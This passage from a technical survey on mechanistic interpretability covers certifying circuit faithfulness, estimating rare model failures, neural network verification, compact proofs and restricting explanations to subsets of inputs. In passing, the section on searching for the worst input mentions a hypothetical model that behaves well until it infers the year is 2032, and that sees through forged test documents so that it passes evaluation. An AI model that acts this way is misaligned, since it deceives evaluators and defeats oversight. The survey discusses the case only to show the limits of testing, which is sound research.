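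Three heads do almost as well as 13 because they are name movers whose activity is copied from a run of the intact model. That activity already contains the answer that the other heads helped to compute. The experiment therefore shows that restoring these heads' activity restores the answer, but it doesn't test whether the three heads could compute the answer with everything else ablated.

All these guarantees concern averages. A circuit with a certified mean of 0.95 could still score 0 on 5 per cent of prompts. Asiaee also clips the IOI score to between 0 and 1, so a prompt where the patch pushes the model strongly towards the wrong name counts the same as one where it has no effect. A researcher could instead certify the tail probability by setting Y to 1 when the discrepancy exceeds the tolerance and to 0 otherwise. The mean of Y is then the failure rate, but ruling out a rate of one in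 a million again takes millions of runs.

A researcher can also certify the average error under the worst intervention on a limited list, which is the mixed measure of Beckers and colleagues. This means estimating a separate mean for each intervention and dividing the permitted error probability among the estimates, a correction that Asiaee recommends for comparing many circuits. For 100 interventions and a half-width of 0.01, this takes about 41,500 runs per intervention. The method works because the researcher can list and test every intervention, which is seldom possible for inputs.

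Directing the draws towards failures saved few runs in Asiaee's tests. To show that a simplified model with an IIA of about 0.55 was below 0.70, sampling that learned from earlier failures took a median of 118 runs, while plain random sampling took 88. To certify that a model with an IIA of about 0.92 was at least 0.90, directed sampling took a median of 3,800 runs and random sampling took 1,217. Failures were so common in the first task that random sampling found them immediately. Directed sampling helps more when failures are rare, if the researcher has some idea where they are.

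### Failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center has studied how to estimate the probability of events that a random sample would likely miss. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn from a precisely specified distribution. Wu and Hilton care about such small probabilities mainly because rare inputs can become much more common when a model is in use, especially if someone chooses them on purpose.

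The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. The rare event was a particular token, chosen in advance, getting the highest logit. Its true probability, measured by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs.

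Two of their methods use importance sampling, the same reweighting that Asiaee uses. They sample inputs that favour the event more often, then weight the results to correct for this. One method treats each position in the input separately and makes a token more likely if it tends to raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the logit, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

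Their other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs, so they don't need to find the event. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's final internal activity on each input and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how often the target would have the highest logit. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

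Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
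| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary random sampling, which would almost never produce the event. Importance sampling did best, but overestimating every probability tenfold would give the same loss, about 1.4. Even these figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to true probabilities, partly to remove estimates of exactly zero. A researcher facing a real rare failure would not have those true probabilities.

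In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

They also propose a method that estimates the probability in stages. It starts with many simulated activity vectors and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's output. It discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers, randomly changes the copies while keeping their scores from falling below the current threshold, and then raises the threshold. If one vector in ten passes each of seven stages, the estimated probability is 0.1^7, or one in ten million. This method was less biased than QLD, but its errors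 varied more from token to token. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not a safety certificate. The simulated vectors come from a distribution fitted to ordinary activity, which may be wrong in the tail, and some vectors may not correspond to any possible text. The estimates are also hard to check, because even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event. The measured probability used as the reference therefore has a standard error of nearly 50 per cent.

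Newer work from the Alignment Research Center avoids running samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the input distribution and approximate how each layer changes the means, variances and higher-order statistics of the activity. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method used about as much computation as running 5,700 samples. Its relative error was below 30 per cent for probabilities of around two in a million, which are 100 times too small for a sample of that size to detect reliably.

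Those networks had random weights, however. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for networks before training, and they expect that guarantees for trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes the conjecture behind this research, which is that analyzing a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. If that is true, a good enough explanation of a network would itself yield the probability of rare failures.

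None of these studies estimated a circuit's discrepancy, but the problem has the form their methods handle. The random input is a prompt together with its patch input, and the rare event is a discrepancy above the tolerance. The methods also require a precisely specified input distribution, which the IOI templates provide.

Importance sampling would carry over most directly. Suppose a circuit fails only when two particular names, each with a probability of 1/100, appear in particular places along with a particular object, which has a probability of 1/8. The failure rate is then 1 in 80,000. If the researcher draws each of those three words half of the time, one run in eight fails. Each failure has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate matches the true rate of 1/80,000. But the researcher first has to find out which words matter. Sampling that favours the wrong ones will probably produce no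 failures and an estimate of zero.

The extrapolation methods would need more changes. In Wu and Hilton's setting, the event depends on the final activations of one run, but the discrepancy depends on those of both the full model's run and the ablated model's run. A researcher could join the two activation vectors and use the discrepancy as the score that rises from stage to stage. The fitted distribution would then have to be accurate in the tail for both runs at once, and the existing methods already make large errors with one run.

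### Searching for the worst input

Researchers can also search for the largest discrepancy directly, for instance by replacing one word at a time and keeping every change that increases it. The largest discrepancy they find is a lower bound on the maximum.

A search that finds no failures does not put an upper bound on the probability of failure. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is designed to be easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so nobody could find an input that produces one particular hash, although it is easy to estimate how often a random input would do so. In Hilton's less artificial example, a model behaves well until it concludes from the documents it reads that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and keep behaving well.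 The search would then fail because the testers could not forge convincing documents.

A search that finds no failures is informative only if the researcher knows how often it finds failures that exist. One could measure this on circuits with deliberately planted failures, but the result would apply only to failures like the planted ones. Wu and Hilton point out that models trained to withstand one search method are often still vulnerable to another.

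One can also extrapolate from the largest values in a sample to larger ones not yet seen, but this requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often queries in use will exceed a risk level that no test query reached. Its forecasts were accurate when they assumed a Gumbel tail, a shape that the largest values of many common distributions approach. Forecasts that assumed a log-normal tail underestimated the extreme values only moderately but the frequency of bad queries enormously. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also uses the statistics of extreme values to predict the worst risk on unseen queries.

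Such forecasts cover a limited number of future inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones, not every input in a domain. They also assume that unseen extremes arise in the same way as the largest sampled values, which can easily be false for a circuit. If a component outside the circuit matters only on inputs that the sample lacks, its effect is missing from every sampled discrepancy, and a tail fitted to those discrepancies will leave it out too.

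## Can agreement on every input be proved?

A proof that a circuit agrees with the full model on every input has to cover inputs that nobody has sampled. If the domain is finite and small enough, running both on every input is a proof. For example, if the 15 IOI templates are filled in from 100 names, eight places and eight objects, they generate about 9.5 million prompts. With mean ablation, a computer could run both the circuit and the full model on all of them. Resample ablation makes this impractical. If any prompt can be paired with any three-name patch input from the same template, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ pairs, which would take almost 19 years at a million pairs per second. When inputs vary continuously, as the pixels of an image do in theory, it is impossible to test them all.

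### How a verifier works

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that proves statements about whole regions of inputs without running the network on each one. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs. The verifier finds an input in the region with an unacceptable output, proves that there is none, or runs out of time. The most studied use is to prove that an image classifier's answer stays the same under any change of at most ε to each pixel. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) is a theoretical introduction that extends to transformers.

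Many of these methods rely on ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, and its maximum over a simple region is easy to find. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

Verifiers therefore usually start with approximate bounds. They enclose the bent ReLU function between two straight lines and use those lines to bound the output. If the bound rules out every unacceptable output, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem, for instance into one case where a certain unit is on and one where it is off, and computes tighter bounds for each. The leading verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN.

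### Joining the circuit to the full model

Verifiers normally examine one network, but a circuit claim compares two. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) therefore places a copy of the circuit next to the full model, connects both to the same input and treats the pair as a single network. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

Accounting for the shared input makes these bounds much tighter. Suppose the full model computes ReLU(x) + 0.1 · ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1, and the circuit leaves out the second unit. The model's output lies between 0 and 1.05 and the circuit's between 0 and 1, so these ranges alone would allow a gap of 1.05. But for any given x, the first unit has the same value in both networks and cancels out, leaving a gap of 0.1 · ReLU(x − 0.5), which is at most 0.05.

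Hadad and colleagues define two properties that a verifier can certify in this way. Let f_M be the full model's output, f_C the circuit's, and x₁, …, x_k some chosen inputs.

- A circuit is input-robust if |f_C(z) − f_M(z)| ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of one of the chosen inputs. The components outside the circuit have fixed values, which are zero in the experiments.
- A circuit is patching-robust if |f_C(x_j | z) − f_M(x_j)| ≤ δ for every chosen input x_j and every patch input z in a stated region. This is resample ablation with z as the patch input.

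Input robustness and patching robustness are both forms of worst-case faithfulness. Input robustness takes the maximum over inputs for one ablation, while patching robustness takes it over patch inputs for a few fixed inputs. With a third copy of the network, the verifier can vary the input and the patch input together and so bound the maximum over all pairs.

### Certified circuits for small image networks

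Hadad and colleagues tested the method on networks for four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images used to steer a taxiing aircraft). The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which each detect one pattern anywhere in the image, for the others. They searched for a separate circuit for each batch of three images, using at least 100 batches per dataset.

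The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. The ordinary version removes a component if the circuit stays within δ of the model on the three images. The certified version removes it only if the verifier proves that the circuit stays within δ throughout the regions around those images. Afterwards, the verifier checks the ordinary circuits on the same regions.

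| Dataset | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuit: robust | Certified circuit: size | Search time, ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

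The search guarantees that all certified circuits are robust, so the more informative results are about ordinary circuits. Most of them fail very close to images on which they match the model, and one to three more components are usually enough to prevent this. An ordinary circuit counts as failing if it exceeds δ at even one point in the region, however slightly, so the percentages don't show how often a circuit fails within the region or by how much.

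For the three classifiers, even a certified circuit may choose a different class from the model. The certificates cover only the logit of the correct class, with a δ of 2 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 for the traffic signs, and they don't limit changes in the other logits. Even if the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the correct class's logit divides its odds against each other class by about 148.

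A stricter criterion on MNIST required each of the circuit's logits to stay within 4 of the model's. Only 6 per cent of ordinary circuits met it, and the certified circuits contained an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

The regions are small, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.015 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for the traffic signs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the ordinary circuits was robust, and the certified ones grew to 28.8 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the certified circuit, and a circuit that contains almost the whole network is easy to certify but explains very little.

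A component has to stay in a certified circuit if the verifier can't settle its removal in time, so some components may stay that the circuit doesn't need. The CIFAR-10 search took about 41 seconds per component, close to the 45-second limit for a single query.

### What the patching certificates cover

To test patching robustness, the ordinary searches were run with zero or mean ablation, and the verifier then checked the resulting circuits over a continuous range of patch inputs.

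| Dataset | Robust, found with zero ablation | Robust, found with mean ablation | Sizes: zero / mean / certified | Certified search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 176 s |

The percentages exclude circuits whose final check timed out, which happened in 31 per cent of cases for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 circuits are much larger here than in the first experiment, at about 65 of 72 filters, because δ was 0.1 instead of 2.

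The patch inputs in these tests were slightly altered versions of the same image. In resample ablation on a language model, the patch input is usually a different sentence with a different answer, which is a much harder test. If the radius were zero, the patch input would be the original image, every component outside the circuit would keep its normal activity, and even an empty circuit would pass. Consistent with this, the average certified circuit on MNIST had 23.2 neurons at a radius of 0.05 and 11.3 at a radius of 0.005. In a related experiment that varied both the input and the patch input, the search once returned an empty circuit. A patching certificate is therefore informative about how a network finds its answer only if the region includes patch inputs that have a different answer.

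### Why enlarging a circuit can break it

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that passes a test, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six components that takes two binary digits, x₁ and x₂. It combines its components by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

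The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit passes if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs when the components outside it are zero. Four circuits that pass are minimal in increasingly strong senses:

- {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is quasi-minimal, because it contains at least one component, such as v₁, whose removal breaks it.
- {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, because removing any one component breaks it. Removing v₂ and v₃ together does not.
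- {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because no smaller circuit inside it passes.
- {v₁} is cardinally minimal, because no circuit with fewer components passes.

A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck at {v₁, v₂, v₃}. To reach {v₁}, which passes, it would have to go through {v₁, v₂} or {v₁, v₃}, which both fail. This can happen because the test is not monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit can make it fail.

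With a monotonic test, a single round of removals always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it ended in a circuit C that contained a smaller passing circuit C′. Some component c would be in C but not in C′. When the search tried removing c, the remaining components included all of C′, so by monotonicity they would have passed. The search would then have removed c, so c could not be in C, which is a contradiction.

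A worst-case test over both inputs and patch inputs is monotonic, meaning that adding a component to the circuit can't raise the maximum discrepancy, under two conditions. The patch region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activity from different patch inputs must itself be the activity on some patch input. An added component responds to the actual input instead of the patch input, but its new value was already among the permitted patch values. The larger circuit therefore produces no output that the test of the smaller one didn't cover. The average discrepancy can still rise, because adding a component can move the circuit further from the model on common inputs.

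The condition about mixtures is hard to meet. In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ are equal on every input, so no input gives v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 0. If the patch values all come from one arbitrary input, {v₁} passes, because the patched v₂ and v₃ cancel. But {v₁, v₂} fails, because v₂ takes its value from the actual input and v₃ from the patch input. If the test also allowed mixtures of several patch inputs, it would be monotonic, but the smallest passing circuit would be {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. Trained networks also have components with correlated activity. In their experiments on minimality, Hadad and colleagues chose a patch region slightly larger than the input region, which meets the first condition but doesn't ensure the second.

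Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that a circuit is as small as possible. If removing a set of components from the full model makes it fail the test, every passing circuit must contain at least one component from that set. The smallest collection that includes a component from every such set is the smallest passing circuit. For MNIST, Hadad and colleagues looked at the 6,579 sets of up to three neurons. This gave a lower limit on the size of a passing circuit, and some circuits from the one-at-a-time search were exactly that size.

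### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Faster computers and better verifiers may not be enough to find minimal circuits in large networks. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the effort of finding circuits in multilayer perceptrons grows with network size. In the basic problem, a circuit must have at most u neurons and give exactly the same output as the full model when all other neurons are removed.

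Finding a circuit that matches the network on one given input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, since it only requires running the circuit on that input, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. If the circuit has to match on all possible inputs, even checking it is hard, because one bad input is enough to refute the claim. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is strictly harder than NP. They suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail beyond it.

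The problem remains hard for shallow networks, even if an approximately smallest circuit is enough. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum size, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is easy, however. The neurons are first put in some order. Removing none of them preserves the output, and removing all of them breaks it. The search tests removing the first half, then keeps halving the interval between a number of removals that is safe and one that isn't. With 1,000 neurons, about ten tests are enough to find a circuit that still works but breaks if the next neuron is removed. This circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that it doesn't need. Whether a quasi-minimal circuit for all possible inputs can be found quickly is an open question.

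These results describe the hardest networks of each size, and training may produce easier ones. Solvers for NP-complete problems also handle many large practical cases. But Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far gives little reason to expect trained networks to be easy in general.

### Certificates for language models

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both verified circuit discovery and proofs built on mechanistic explanations still work only on small models. Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the network is not linear even when every on-off pattern is known. Choosing a region is also difficult for text, because a small region around the vectors for "Mary" will usually contain no other name. A certificate for that region wouldn't cover the same sentence about Erica.

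In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) obtained a certificate at the scale of GPT-2 small by changing the model. The task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani trained a model with activation and attention functions that are easier to verify, removed its normalisation steps, and replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose positions by simple rules. Further training adjusted only how these programs read and write information. The final circuit has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to one of the programs, and from that program to the output.

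The certificate covers 1,280 listed prompts and establishes four things:

- The circuit chooses the correct quotation mark on every prompt.
- Its choice doesn't depend on the quoted content.
- Each of the three connections is necessary on at least one prompt, in fact on 640.
- Adding up to 0.01 to or subtracting it from each number in the circuit's final activity vector never changes the choice.

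Only the last property involves a continuous region. Somani acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts is enough to check the circuit's choices, which the proof compares with the correct answers. The altered full model also chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts when Somani ran it, so the circuit and the altered model agree on those prompts, but only about which of the two marks is more likely. The certificate doesn't cover the rest of the vocabulary, other prompts or the original model, before its heads were replaced. Somani reports one input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

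Somani built this circuit after failing to find small ones that were exact on new prompts. One circuit for a similar task with brackets was right on all the prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Another, found using more prompts, was right on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 attention heads. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt in 512.

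The model can reach the answer without the certified circuit. When Somani disabled the two heads before replacing them, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something different: that the choice of components would survive small changes to the dataset used to find them. Their method deletes each example at random with a probability p, runs an existing search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if, with high confidence, the search would include it in more than a share τ of such runs. The membership of these components then stays the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

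r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

With the main settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives r = 1. Larger datasets allow a larger r. The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence because it depends on random deletions.

This certificate does not cover agreement with the full model, and some of the circuits disagree with it often. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits were right 95 per cent of the time and the full model 78 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 17 per cent of the images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the figures were 94 and 7 per cent. Anani and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as a strength, but each circuit was found for one class and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that gave that class as its answer to every image would get a perfect score.

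### Proving a bound on an average

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on a model's average accuracy rather than its performance on the worst input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as it gives the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

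Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second is that calculation for one particular model. The length of the calculation counts as the length of the proof.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
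| Check only simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that the model's success on some sequences guarantees its success on others. For example, the proof can cover (10, 50, 20, 30) by checking only sequences that keep the maximum of 50 and the final 30 and contain at most one other number, either 10 or 20. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

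The shortest proofs also replace parts of the model with simpler approximations that follow from the explanation. Whatever these leave out could help or harm the answer, so the proof assumes the most harmful value, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. A sequence counts as correct only if the model would still get it right under that assumption, and the guaranteed accuracy is the share of sequences that pass. The proof takes a worst case over what the explanation leaves out and an average over inputs.

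The last two rows of the table show how much a proof's bound can depend on the way it combines worst cases. Suppose one part of the model contributes y to the output and another contributes −y + e, where y lies between 0 and 10 and e between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1. But if we minimize each part separately, we get 0 and −10.1, which add up to a bound of −10.1. This is much lower than necessary because the two minima use different values of y. Moving the −y from the second part to the first before taking the minima gives the true minimum of −0.1. A similar rearrangement doubled the guaranteed accuracy in the table with about the same amount of computation.

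Such a rearrangement requires knowing how the parts are related. Gross and colleagues find that the main obstacle to short proofs is error with no known structure. Suppose an explanation ignores 1,000 small effects of +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are independent, they typically add up to about 0.3 in size, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. In the transformers, the matrix that determines attention is the product of four others, each of which is simple except for a small error. Assuming the worst about how these errors combine gave a limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Errors can compound this way at every layer, so the problem is likely to be worse in deeper networks.

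A proof must assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out, so a better explanation generally allows a tighter bound. Among proofs that approximate attention by a single pattern, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to one pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. A tight bound is evidence that an explanation is accurate, and a short proof is evidence that it is simple.

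These proofs score a model against the right answers, but the general form of the theorem allows any score. One could score each input 1 if the circuit is within δ of the full model and 0 if it isn't. A lower bound on the average score would then give an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with certainty, not just at the confidence level of a random sample. Gross and colleagues suggest handling unstructured errors by estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case, though the result would no longer be a proof.

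## Can the claim be limited to the inputs where the explanation holds?

When an explanation fails on some inputs, a researcher can keep the strict tolerance and limit the claim to fewer inputs. For example, they could claim that a circuit's output is close to the full model's on every IOI prompt of a certain kind, rather than on most IOI prompts. This is still a worst-case claim, but over a smaller domain. To be useful, it needs a rule for deciding whether a new prompt belongs to the domain without comparing the two outputs, because that comparison would already show whether they agree and leave nothing to predict.

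One can check whether an input falls within a certified region around a single image by measuring its distance from that image, but these regions are very small. Other researchers look for larger domains by studying where an explanation succeeds.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start from an explanation with a middling interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and ask which inputs the successes involve. Their method has four steps:

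1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a variable in the simpler model and find the part of the network's activity that seems to hold it. One way is distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions in the activity until swapping the activity along them changes the output as the simpler model predicts.
3. Draw a graph with one node per input. Connect two inputs if the interchange interventions between them succeed in both directions, with either input as the base and the other as the source. Then look for groups in which nearly all pairs are connected. These groups are the buckets.
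4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

In an ideal bucket, every pair would be connected, so every intervention between two of its inputs would succeed. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and keeps adding the input that leaves the largest share of pairs connected. It stops when that share, called the density, would fall below 0.98. The largest group becomes a bucket. The search then repeats on the remaining inputs, and any left over at the end form the last bucket.

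A bucket of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so it can reach a density of 0.98 even if one input fails with all of the other 99. The method therefore replaces the strict standard with an average over pairs. Li and colleagues chose this because a few failed interventions would otherwise break up a large and mostly coherent group.

### A worked example

To test the method on a known computation, they trained GPT-2 small on a logic task. Each input has six tokens, t₀ to t₅, from which one can work out three facts:

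- o₁ is true if t₂ and t₄ differ.
- o₂ is true if t₀ and t₅ differ.
- o₃ is true if t₁ and t₃ are the same.

The correct answer is "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", and the trained network gave it 99.7 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately began with an incomplete explanation whose only internal variable was the final answer. In layer 7, they found activity that seemed to hold this variable, with an IIA of about 0.78. The main bucket consisted mostly of inputs on which "o₁ and o₂" is false. On those inputs the answer equals o₃, so activity that holds only o₃ can appear to hold the answer.

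We can check this account by calculating the IIA it implies. If the activity holds exactly o₃, an interchange intervention replaces the base's o₃ with the source's and leaves the base's "o₁ and o₂" unchanged. According to the explanation, the output will be the source's answer.

| "o₁ and o₂" in the base | "o₁ and o₂" in the source | Network's output | Predicted output | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
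| False | False | Source's o₃ | Source's o₃ | Always |
| True | True | True | True | Always |
| True | False | True | Source's o₃ | If the source's o₃ is true |
| False | True | Source's o₃ | True | If the source's o₃ is true |

Each of the three facts is true half the time. If they are independent, "o₁ and o₂" is true for a quarter of inputs, and base and source have the same value for it with probability 5/8. In the remaining 3/8 of cases, the outputs agree half the time. The expected IIA is 5/8 + 3/16, or 81 per cent, which is close to the observed 78 per cent.

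In those of these cases where "o₁ and o₂" is false in both inputs, agreement is evidence about what the activity holds, because the swap can turn a true answer into a false one. When "o₁ and o₂" is true in both, the answer is true whatever the experimenter swaps, so agreement provides no evidence.

Li and colleagues also used the buckets to improve the explanation. They added "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable and found activity that encoded it almost perfectly. They then repeated the procedure on an earlier, imperfect match for this variable, and the new buckets separated inputs by o₁. This let them recover the computation "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" and rule out "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which gives the same answers through different steps.

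### Buckets in language tasks

The next test used prompts that list ten events, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and end with a question about who filled a particular container. According to the explanation under test, the model finds the relevant event's position in the list and retrieves the name from that position. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, only 24 per cent of prompt pairs were connected. The good bucket mainly contained questions about the first three events and the last one.

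Li and colleagues then compared two classifiers on new prompts. The first used only the position and accepted prompts about events 1, 2, 3 and 10. Among the prompts it accepted, IIA was 90 per cent and density was 81 per cent. Density is lower because a connection requires success in both directions. The second used features from a sparse autoencoder and achieved an IIA of 98 per cent and a density of 97 per cent. If questions about all ten positions are equally common, the first classifier accepts 40 per cent of prompts. The second classifier's advantage depends partly on how many prompts it accepts, since a classifier can raise IIA by accepting fewer.

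This result is substantial because the bucket includes four positions. Most swaps within it should change which person the model names, and nearly all of them did.

A third experiment looks similar but shows much less. It tested the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activity that is supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, but buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities each had an IIA of about 98 per cent, and a classifier predicted the bucket of new cities with 90 per cent accuracy. But swapping the language of Chicago with that of London should leave the answer unchanged, so activity that had nothing to do with language would also score close to 100 per cent in the English bucket. Li and colleagues conclude that the activity does not represent language in general. A claim restricted to English-speaking cities would be true but uninformative, because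 a bucket supports an explanation only if the variable takes different values within it.

### Several explanations for one task

Limiting an explanation to the inputs where it holds leaves the other inputs unexplained, but a second explanation may cover some of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, divide the inputs among several simple models. Inputs that none of these can handle go to a trivial model, which makes no claim about intermediate steps and so cannot be wrong about them. They measure the strength of the combined explanation by the share of inputs assigned to the non-trivial models.

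They tried this on GPT-2 small after training it to evaluate short logical expressions. When they required an IIA of 100 per cent, single models covered about half of the inputs or less, while two combinations of models covered 75 and 88 per cent. The experiment included all 64 possible inputs, so these results don't depend on generalising to new ones. However, the search scores only interventions between inputs assigned to the same model. If the 56 inputs covered by the better combination were split evenly between two models, the 100 per cent IIA would apply to only 1,568 of the 4,096 possible pairs of base and source inputs.

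Circuits can also be specific to some of a task's inputs. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and searched for a separate circuit for each, keeping 5 per cent of the model's connections. The seven IOI variants differ, for example, in the order of the names, the number of people, or the use of labels like "Person X" instead of names. The researchers then scored each circuit on other variants and counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit's normalised score was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

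Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. For the 21 IOI pairs, the figures were 3, 14 and 4. Replacing names with letters broke transfer in both directions in every model:

| Model | Prompts with names: own circuit | Prompts with names: letter circuit | Prompts with letters: own circuit | Prompts with letters: name circuit |
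|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

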